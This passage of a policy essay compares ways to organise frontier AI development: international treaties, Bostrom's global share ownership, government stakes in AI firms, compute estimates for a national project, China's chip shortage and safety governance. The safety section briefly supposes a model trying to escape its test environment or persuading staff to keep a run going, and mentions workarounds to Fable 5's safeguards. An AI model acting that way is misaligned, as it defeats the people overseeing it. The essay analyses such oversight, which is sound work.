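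It is also unclear why Washington would agree. Forethought cites shared costs, access to foreign researchers and secure chip supplies as incentives, and suggests that allies could threaten to withhold equipment or close their markets. It admits that many of these threats look implausible today but argues that governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close. That may be true, but they would then have little time to negotiate a treaty, split up the weights and build data centres in nine countries. Forethought presents the plan as tentative and still worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power. For now, the plan is mostly useful as preparation for a crisis in which political opinion changes quickly.

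### Bostrom's open global investment

Bostrom proposes leaving AGI to private companies and letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Even China could invest, but no country could hold more than perhaps 20%. The host government could still block a dangerous product or halt development, but would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

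He is undecided on whether there should be one company or several. Little would change from today if there were several. If there were only one, the government could help it buy its competitors, exempt it from competition law and restrict everyone else's access to chips. The two versions are almost separate proposals, because the single company would have a state-supported monopoly even if ordinary investors owned all of it.

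Bostrom's main reasons are practical. Company law already exists, investors already provide the money, and shareholders have a reason to defend the company against seizure. Rival governments would also have something to gain from the company's success, which might make them slightly less eager to race against it or sabotage it, though he doesn't expect them to give up their own projects.

He also argues that global share ownership is fairer than an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. An American project would have a coefficient of about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. He estimates 0.90–0.92 for global share ownership.

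The result slightly favours Bostrom's design. The poorer half of the world owns almost no shares and would get very little from either arrangement unless governments or charities invested on its behalf. Bostrom's comparison also assumes that an American project would share nothing with other countries, but Forethought's treaty reserves equity for countries that have not joined. Bostrom considers more inclusive international projects, but expects them to be slow to create and hard to protect from spies.

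A harder problem for open global investment is that foreign shareholders may not trust the American government to keep its promises, because AGI could become valuable enough to make breaking them seem worthwhile. Bostrom proposes making the company difficult to seize in practice. It could put data centres and weights in several countries, and foreign governments could hold digital keys that its American data centres need to keep running. Shutting those data centres down would require a large enough group of countries acting together. An American president would probably see the keys as a threat to national security, so this part of the plan may be the hardest to get approved.

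The Fable 5 suspension showed a different weakness. The US government stopped all foreign use of Anthropic's best models without taking any shares in the company. A foreign investor in Anthropic would have kept all its ownership rights but lost access to the models. Bostrom accepts that the host government might restrict access in this way and that rivals would keep building their own AI as a result. Shares can compensate another country for some of the money it misses out on, but they offer little protection to a country that fears American military power.

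### From 5% to 50% for the public

OpenAI's proposal for public shareholding would leave its managers in charge. Altman first raised the idea with Trump in 2025, and in April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. The Financial Times reported in July that shares given to the government under Altman's 5% plan would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and helps pay residents an annual dividend. Ziady (2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*) notes that the plan might need an act of Congress and that it was unclear whether other companies supported it.

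The value of the gift depends on which valuation is used. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, which would make 5% worth $42.6 billion. OpenAI was later reported to be seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The same 5% would then be worth $70 billion, but nobody has yet paid that price.

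If the fund distributed 5% of its value each year, OpenAI's shares would provide $2.1 billion at the lower valuation and $3.5 billion at the higher one, or about $6 or $10 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. Neither amount would make much difference to a household. Similar contributions from Google, Meta and others would raise the payments, and the shares might become far more valuable if AGI arrives. Until then, the plan would be more useful as a symbol than as a replacement for lost wages.

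Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking ten times as much. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that the government would get votes and board seats, and citizens would receive direct payments. Sanders argues that developers built their models from humanity's collective knowledge and should not keep all the gains. At the two valuations, half of OpenAI would be worth $426 billion or $700 billion, assuming the tax did not lower the company's value.

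Sanders' proposal would probably drive share prices down, because investors would wonder whether Congress might do it again. David Sacks called it a "stupidity tax" and warned that government shareholdings could lead to nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Supporters could reply that a single tax, fixed in law, is more predictable than a series of deals with the president. The companies would also challenge the tax in court, arguing that it is really a seizure without compensation.

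Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, make the opposite criticism, that the fund could benefit AI companies. They think the companies are willing to give up shares because the companies expect to get back more through favourable policies once the government has an investment to protect. They prefer a tax on the energy that AI companies use, along with publicly built AI. An energy tax would raise money whether or not the companies made a profit, and the government would not gain when their share prices rose.

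### Trump's statements and the Intel deal

Trump has repeatedly welcomed government shareholdings but has been much less clear about when he would act. When he raised the idea of a public partnership with AI companies in June 2026, he said his team would look into it. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports that Anthropic was not involved in the discussions. When a TIME interviewer asked at the start of October about taking stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He firmly rejected nationalising the leading laboratories in the same interview, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

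By late November he was talking about a stake in Nvidia. He told CNBC he would have loved one but did not want anyone to sue the government for insider trading, then told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late". Semafor reported on 1 December that he had not yet raised the idea with Nvidia but had discussed it with officials, who thought people should take it seriously. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected because Nvidia doesn't need government aid.

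Intel needed help when it gave the government a stake in August 2025. The administration provided $8.9 billion for nearly 10% of the company and became its largest shareholder. Most of the money had already been promised to Intel. International Business Times UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) breaks the sum down into $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. Some reports give a total of $11.1 billion because they include $2.2 billion in earlier grants. The government can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*.

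Trump told TIME that the Intel investment had already made $60 billion. That gain is only on paper until the government sells, and one success is little evidence of how the rest of its portfolio will perform. By December the administration had acquired or agreed to acquire stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Most are in chips, minerals and energy, and none is a leading developer of frontier models. Congress authorised the 2008 bank rescues but did not specifically approve this programme.

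Intel is a poor precedent for OpenAI in one important way. The government could offer Intel money it badly wanted, while OpenAI can raise larger sums from private investors. Washington can offer OpenAI or Nvidia mainly favourable treatment, such as fast approvals or protection from stricter rules. A deal on those terms would cost the Treasury less but be harder to defend.

### A claim on profits is different from a vote

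As with Bostrom's share classes, a government can have a claim on profits without much of a vote, or the reverse:

- **Intel:** the government shares in any gains but has no board seat, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters.
- **U.S. Steel:** the government's "golden share" lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions, but gives it no ordinary claim on profits.
- **Nvidia's sales to China:** under a rule from January 2026, the government takes a cut of the revenue from certain chips. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) points out that this is not a shareholding.

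A 5% stake in OpenAI would be almost entirely a claim on profits, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and a new shareholder could not elect any. At Meta, Zuckerberg could outvote the fund on everything. Even half of OpenAI's shares might not bring control while the foundation kept its right to appoint directors, so the board seats in Sanders's bill matter as much as the size of the stake.

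The government can also influence a company in which it has no shares. Nvidia's board removed Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026 and reinstated him less than two weeks later, allegedly after intense lobbying from the White House. If so, officials influenced a board's most important decision without casting a vote. A small shareholding might add little to this power, but it would give the government a financial reason to use it.

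### When the regulator owns shares

Suppose the government owns 5% of OpenAI and safety officials want to delay a model. If the delay cut the company's $852 billion value by a tenth, the public fund would lose about $4.3 billion. With a 50% stake, it would lose $42.6 billion. The officials might still order the delay, but the Treasury and everyone expecting a dividend would have a new reason to oppose them.

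Owning shares in only one developer would create a second problem. If the government had owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic when it suspended Fable 5, Anthropic could reasonably have suspected that officials were helping their own investment. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, compares this to a referee with a stake in one of the teams.

Altman's proposal reduces this problem because every leading company would be asked for the same 5%. Officials would gain less from favouring one company over another, but they would still gain from protecting all of them against start-ups, free open models and any safety rule that lowered profits across the industry. The Decoder warns that a government with large holdings might also feel obliged to rescue the companies if they ran out of money.

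This conflict already exists in a milder form, because the federal government takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. That is a much larger claim on future profits than a 5% shareholding, and few people conclude that it prevents the government from regulating companies. But tax revenue comes from the whole economy, so a policy that hurts one company may help another taxpayer. The value of a shareholding depends on one company's share price, which changes every day and which a president can boast about.

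Nvidia is the clearest example of this conflict. The government decides which chips the company may sell to China, and already receives money when it approves certain sales. Owning shares in Nvidia would give the government another reason to put revenue ahead of security. Trump himself owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to financial disclosures cited by CBS News. The White House says independent institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest.

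A public fund could avoid some of these problems if it held non-voting shares, published its accounts and had managers who took no instructions from regulators. Several former Biden officials have proposed a formal investment fund, and one proposal would make it accountable to Congress. The Cato Institute opposes the idea because it would make Trump's improvised portfolio permanent. Cato also reports that Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, sees government stakes in the AI supply chain as "an important point of leverage" for a future president who wants to regulate the industry. People who want that leverage are unlikely to support a fund limited to non-voting shares.

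## Which form would move fastest?

A frontier project's speed depends on its funding, how much compute it can put into one training run, who it can hire, how quickly it can buy equipment and get permits, how much work it duplicates, and how much competitive pressure it faces. No form is best at all of these. American companies have raised so much money that public funding would make little difference now, so a government could speed them up mainly by combining their compute or getting them electricity sooner. In China, the shortage of advanced chips probably matters more to speed than who runs the developers.

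### Epoch AI's estimate for a national project

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that the American government could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027 if it pooled the private sector's AI chips and spent as large a share of GDP as the country's most famous projects did. That run would be 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and 500 times as large as the biggest known in July 2025, when the paper was published.

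They reached this figure in two ways. One starts from money. NASA's whole budget peaked at about 0.8% of GDP in the Apollo years, which would now be $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho assumed three years of such spending, with 80% of it going on chips whose value for money improves by 30% a year. The project then uses all its chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their rated speed:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

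The final 2 is there because chips run twice as fast when they do less precise arithmetic.

The other method starts from Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho projected that the United States would have chips equivalent to 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, and that these could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, the total would be about 1.8 × 10²⁹, close to their headline figure.

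They estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Gas plants already planned for 2027 would supply 8.8 gigawatts, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority for equipment. They concluded that electricity would not limit the project before chips did.

Their power figure looks too low. They seem to have assumed that a chip running at 40% of its rated speed draws only 40% of its rated power, but chips in training usually draw much more than that. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100s. At the same rate, 27 million H100s would need about 30 gigawatts. Even if efficiency improved by 40% a year for two more years and every chip matched that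 standard, the project would need about 15 gigawatts. That would be very hard to deliver to one site by 2027, though the project could spread the run over several.

### What private companies have overtaken

| | National project by the end of 2027, according to Berg and Ho | Private companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $244 billion a year | $720–740 billion planned for 2026 by four companies |
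| Chips in the United States | Equivalent to 27 million H100s | Roughly 38 million, if sales have kept growing at the recent rate |
| Chips at one site | All 27 million, in the hardest case | About 1.1 million at the largest |
| Largest possible run in 100 days | 2 × 10²⁹ operations | About 7.5 × 10²⁷ at the largest site |

The four companies, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made more than $210 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter alone, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They now spend in four months what Berg and Ho expected a national project to spend in a year. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has planned $278 billion for its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. That spending alone would exceed the Apollo-sized budget.

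Chessen and Martell use a smaller benchmark, a national project that costs 0.4% of GDP at its peak, or about $100 billion a year. The four companies plan to spend about seven times as much. The Senate committee's proposed ceiling of $467.8 million for the Genesis Mission would cover less than six hours of the companies' spending, and the $1.2 billion the White House requested would have covered about 14 hours.

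The comparison with GDP is somewhat exaggerated, because the companies also build abroad and Amazon's total includes warehouses. Investment within the United States in data centres, computing hardware and networks was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is still three and a half times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year.

The figure of 38 million chips is a rough projection. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, two-thirds of them in that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of new sales has grown about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 53 million by the end of 2026. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and that share of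 53 million is about 38 million. Some of these chips will not be installed yet, but the country has probably passed Berg and Ho's number about a year early.

Public money could matter again if investors lose patience. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America expects the largest data-centre owners to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. A government that added another 0.4% of GDP would increase that total by only about a tenth. It could replace part of what private investors withdrew, but it would struggle to speed up a boom of this size with money alone.

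### What pooling would add

Many developers and customers share the companies' chips, so the totals are a poor guide to the largest model anyone can train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half between them. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and older uses such as choosing which Instagram posts to show people.

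Epoch AI's rough figures for the five developers add up to between 6 and 7 million H100s, nearly four times what OpenAI had. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, so merging the five would have put the combined project about a year ahead of OpenAI, a gain that a merger can provide only once. Using a different method, Berg and Ho estimated that pooling would multiply the compute behind the largest project by four or five, worth about a year of progress, even if the government added nothing else.

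The government could go further and take every AI chip in the country. On the projection above, it could then train Berg and Ho's model today, a year early. But it would have to shut down ChatGPT, Claude and much of the American cloud industry for over three months. The chips are also scattered. Epoch AI's database lists 86 sites, which together hold only about 44% of the world's AI compute. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, the largest site Epoch AI projected for the summer of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, could perform about 7.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, one 27th of their national run. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates a Microsoft site's capacity with a method that would give Colossus 2 little more than half that many operations.

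Developers may not want one gigantic run. At the end of 2024 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s, enough for 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, which came out the following August, is 6.6 × 10²⁵. If that is roughly right, OpenAI could have trained a model with about 40 times as much compute, but chose to use some of its chips to serve customers and a great many to run experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that the final run is a small part of research spending at OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax.

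A merged project would therefore probably use much of its extra compute for experiments, and it is hard to predict how much faster the project would move as a result. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a thousandfold increase in scale would require many intermediate tests, which take time whatever the budget. They suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than expected.

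Sharing results might help more than sharing chips. Five companies that keep their methods secret must be repeating many of one another's experiments, including the failures. A merger would plausibly save a lot of this duplicated work, but outsiders can't tell how much because developers rarely publish what didn't work. Some repetition is also useful as a check.

Companies already pool some compute without a government merging them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, although the two companies compete. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been increasing their compute faster than the rest of the industry. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two companies with 20% of the world's compute would have 40% in two and a half years if they quadrupled theirs annually while the world's total tripled. The longer this continues,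 the less a government would gain by merging the developers.

### Electricity, permits and purchasing

Private companies can build very quickly. xAI says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that others told it Colossus 1 would take 24 months and that it finished in 122 days. This is the company's own account, but Berg and Ho also give a little over four months. They write that people in the industry would normally consider 16 months very impressive, though xAI did start with an existing, empty factory.

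Power plants take much longer to build. Berg and Ho, citing an earlier Epoch AI report, say that plants above 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years. The land, permits and priority orders that only a government can provide would make the most difference here, and a government can provide them through a partnership, without owning a developer or deciding what the developer trains.

If the government uses a priority order to give one project the next hundred gas turbines, that project speeds up, but other buyers have to wait. The country's total computing power grows only if factories make more turbines. The same is true of chips, so priority orders work better for concentrating compute than for increasing it.

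Companies also change their budgets faster than Congress does. Between January and July 2026, the four companies raised their plans for the year from about $640 billion to at least $720 billion. Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request for Genesis and had still not agreed on a final sum by late November. This is good evidence only about normal federal budgeting, because Congress can approve large sums in days during a crisis. Money also does not remove every delay. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late with new capacity.

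Competition probably adds to the companies' speed. In Epoch AI's records, the largest AI data centre changed six times between June 2025 and May 2026, among sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Rapidly growing demand could explain much of this without any rivalry, so the pattern supports the claim that competition adds speed but does not prove it. A single American project would have no domestic rivals, and competitive pressure would come mainly from China.

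### China can coordinate, but it lacks chips

About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in China, including chips that China makes itself. Other counts range from just over 5%, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, to about 15%, in a 2025 dataset of supercomputers. The lowest figure covers chips that Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, but the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. None of these counts includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese data as a lower bound.

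Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total, which implies that the country had the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million. If Beijing had merged every AI chip in China into a single project, it would have had only slightly more computing power than one American company.

Pooling chips could still let China carry out much larger training runs. A tenth of the country's chips, used together for 100 days, could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, some 70 times as many as the largest known Chinese runs. But the chips would need to work well together, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by a data-centre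 contractor, reports that a new state network linking 40 cities can reach 98% of a single data centre's efficiency. That efficiency would be extremely useful if it held for training large models, but the figure is a claim by the network's builders, and no leading Chinese developer is known to have trained a frontier model that way.

State coordination cannot easily fix the shortage of new chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about processors, arguing that China could make tens of millions a year if its advanced factories made nothing else, which the state could order. But those processors would also need fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much as Huawei in 2026, though the gap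 could narrow to 11 times by 2028.

Beijing is also making the chip shortage worse in the short term. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Chinese customers may use Nvidia's H200 chips only inside China, but Beijing has told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, which leaves them almost nowhere to use the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029. Officials are accepting slower progress now in the hope that guaranteed customers will help Huawei catch up later.

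China's strength is in construction and electricity. Chessen and Martell write that it adds five times as much generating capacity each year as the United States, and they worry that a race of giant projects would favour China. That would be a serious problem for Washington if power were the only limit, but so far it hasn't been. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has local government support and room for many more buildings, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, 7% of Colossus 2's. Each of its buildings has taken about two years.

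### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's index of model capability. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. For 2026, the closest measure is how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which Epoch AI puts at an average of four months. This only approximates China's lag, because some open models come from elsewhere and some Chinese developers keep their best models closed.

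Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, revived the argument over whether China had caught up with the United States. In Moonshot's own tests, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind those two models (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Four to seven months seems a fair estimate of China's lag in 2026.

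China has a seventh of America's compute but is only half a year behind, probably because following takes fewer resources than leading. Chinese developers can read published research, study American products and avoid approaches that have already failed. The lag is therefore a poor guide to how fast a Chinese project would move with nobody to follow. It also isn't evidence of which form is faster, because private companies built the leading models in both countries.

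### Would centralisation slow the work down?

Critics of a national project expect it to lose staff, suffer from secrecy and become bureaucratic. OpenAI's 2023 staff revolt and the intense recruiting between companies are fairly direct evidence for the first concern. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered researchers enormous pay packages, which a government agency on civil-service salaries could not match. A contractor or a partnership could compete, because researchers would keep their employer and their shares. The risk of losing staff therefore depends heavily on the form a national project takes.

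The effect of secrecy is less certain. A classified project would certainly lose some foreign researchers and outside advice. But the leading companies already hide their methods from one another, and a merged project might let their best people talk freely, as scientists did inside Los Alamos despite the strict secrecy around it. It is unclear whether this would outweigh the loss of contact with everyone else.

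Some direct evidence that bureaucracy slows AI development comes from China, where officials reportedly set DeepSeek back months by encouraging it to train on Huawei chips. Most of the other evidence is analogy with slow defence programmes, while supporters of a national project draw analogies with fast government programmes. *IV. The Project*, from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, predicts that fear of China will change the mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027 and that officials will then act as they did in wartime. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb in about three years once it had top priority, and Operation Warp Speed had a vaccine in seven months.

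These cases show that a government can move fast when a project matters enough to it, but they are weaker evidence that it would move faster than the companies it replaced. The Manhattan Project had no private competitor, and Warp Speed left the companies in charge of their own vaccines. A national AI project would have to interrupt several organisations that are already moving quickly, and if the merged organisation took a year to work smoothly, the delay would cancel the whole advantage of pooling their resources.

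Google offers the best test of how long a merger of frontier laboratories might take. In April 2023 it merged its two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, and the combined group announced its first Gemini model that December. By late 2025, its Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Epoch AI's index. Such a merger can therefore work without a long delay, but Google already owned both laboratories, and their staff did not need security clearances to keep their jobs.

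## Which form would be safest?

How a frontier project is organised can affect its safety through competitive pressure, security of the weights, the expertise of the people in charge, outside scrutiny, and the power to stop work. A single government-led project would have no domestic rivals and might guard its weights better, but it would be much harder for outsiders to check. Private developers stopped work several times in 2026, though mostly for weeks and always on terms they set themselves. Most of the safeguards proposed for a national project could also apply to private companies, so a law that let someone other than the developer stop its work would probably improve safety more than changing who owns it.

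### Would one project be more careful than several?

A developer that spends months on safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, accepts that merging the Western developers would reduce this competitive pressure, but gives several reasons why the gain could be small. Teams inside a merged project might still race one another. Regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Companies also have reasons to compete on safety. They can publish their research, look for faults in one another's products and sell safer systems to customers who can tell the difference.

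The events of 2026 support both sides. Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its pledge to pause. But Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also builds its own models, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. And after Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI made a similar promise.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this kind of imitation a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, though he has an obvious interest in believing it. It probably works best for practices that are cheap and visible. Giving evaluators desks and laptops costs very little, whereas a company that stopped training for six months could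 lose its position.

The number of projects also affects the chance of an accident. Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance of a disastrous accident in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such accident is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. A single project would be safer if it kept its own risk below that. But the five developers use similar methods and may all make the same mistake. Their combined risk would then be lower than 9.6%, which would weaken the case for merging them.

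Pooling the compute of the leading American developers might also put a merged project about a year ahead of where OpenAI would be alone, and it could slow down and spend that year on safety. Forethought warns that a government that had merged the companies to beat China would find slowing down politically difficult, and that China might speed up in response.

### Would a single project protect its weights better?

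A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and closer help from the intelligence agencies. It would also be a more attractive target. Spies might attack it before its defences were ready, and it might have as many employees and buildings to protect as the companies it replaced. Forethought expects theft to become harder but attempts to become more determined, and can't say which effect would be larger. It concludes that a merger would do more to stop criminals than to stop China, because China could respond by putting more effort into stealing the model weights.

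Private companies' security is too weak to stop a determined state. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to eventually reach the fourth of RAND's five security levels on its own, and instead recommended that level for the whole industry. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund count this among the ways the company weakened its commitments. They also cite a claim by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, that nobody can currently reach the fifth level.

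Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The number reflects both the company's effort and how much there was to fix, but it doesn't include a breakdown of how many flaws were serious.

The government has better security expertise, but it has failed to protect its own cyber weapons. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency, which would probably help to guard a national project. Attackers then used one of these tools in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals.

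Officials could also give the same help to several companies, or require them to meet a common standard. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure more than one project. This seems right, since there are only about five leading American developers, although each would need enough staff with security clearances.

Forethought guesses that merging the Western developers would do more harm than good, mostly because it would concentrate power. It stresses how uncertain this is, and puts the risk of catastrophe from badly controlled AI below 10%, lower than many people do. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher could accept most of the analysis and still prefer a single project. Forethought also argues that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between the two arrangements.

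### Safety features for a government-led project

A merger would leave fewer outsiders with the skill and motive to expose bad practice, so a national project would need strong checks of its own. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes what these might be, without arguing for or against such a project. Its summary mentions four priorities but lists only three: finding out how hard it is to make advanced AI behave as intended, keeping the option of abandoning the race, and planning for what happens after AGI arrives.

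She then proposes seven features, most of which a law could also require of private companies.

| Feature | How it would work | Could private companies have to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of dangers | Staff report at set intervals, after large increases in compute, and when a model shows a listed ability; a protected channel handles dissent | Yes, with legal protection for whistleblowers |
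| Pause protocols | Technical staff can halt training; a longer halt needs approval from more senior people | Yes, with inspectors to check that the system works |
| Board oversight | Independent experts can refuse a new training run or a new use of a model | Yes, if a regulator has the same power |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors check the safety work, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe | Yes |
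| Geopolitics division | Officials track foreign AI projects and plan for crises | No, this needs diplomats and intelligence agencies |
| Verification project | Scientists develop ways to check that countries are keeping an AI treaty | Partly; chipmakers could have to help, but a government laboratory would lead |
| Plan for automated research | The board limits how much authority AI systems have and how far they may speed up research | Yes |

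The emergency pause shows how the features would work together. An engineer who saw a model trying to escape its test environment would contact one designated colleague, who could stop the training run immediately. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so it couldn't persuade them to let the run continue. The engineer might have to justify the decision to the internal safety teams within an hour, and the board would decide whether training could resume. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production.

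The project would also have planned checkpoints before and after the first stage of training, before it used a model internally, and before it gave the model access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it was safe to continue. A supermajority of the board would have to agree.

Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for systems much more capable than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore have to pause, perhaps for a long time, and she thinks it should accept this. A government that started the project to get ahead of China would find that hard, and its leaders would be most tempted to ignore the features when they were most valuable.

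The board is supposed to resist this pressure. Its closest model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members make binding decisions on reactor safety. But in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. An AGI board whose members were equally easy to remove would offer little protection against an impatient president. Members would also be hard to find, because the project might already employ most of the people who understood its models.

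In her account, the main advantage of a single project is that it could set one standard for when to stop without the risk of a less careful company overtaking it. A regulator could apply one standard to every American developer, although enforcing it in five organisations would be harder than in one. Neither arrangement would bind developers in China.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed a promise it had held since 2023 to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation.

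Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–24 rate into one, in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is under control, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. But neither promise applies when a careless competitor is level with Anthropic, which is when competition is most dangerous.

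Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its word. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic, partly because a footnote to the old promise had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones. They also accept that a company has less reason to admit a model is dangerous if the admission would force it to stop. They prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would probably not have kept, but worry that other companies will weaken their own promises and offer nothing in return.

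In return, Anthropic now publishes an assessment of its overall risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals with target dates. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons filters. This is useful work, but Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had succeeded. It can also change its rules whenever it likes, and it revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

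### The Hugging Face intrusion and the pauses

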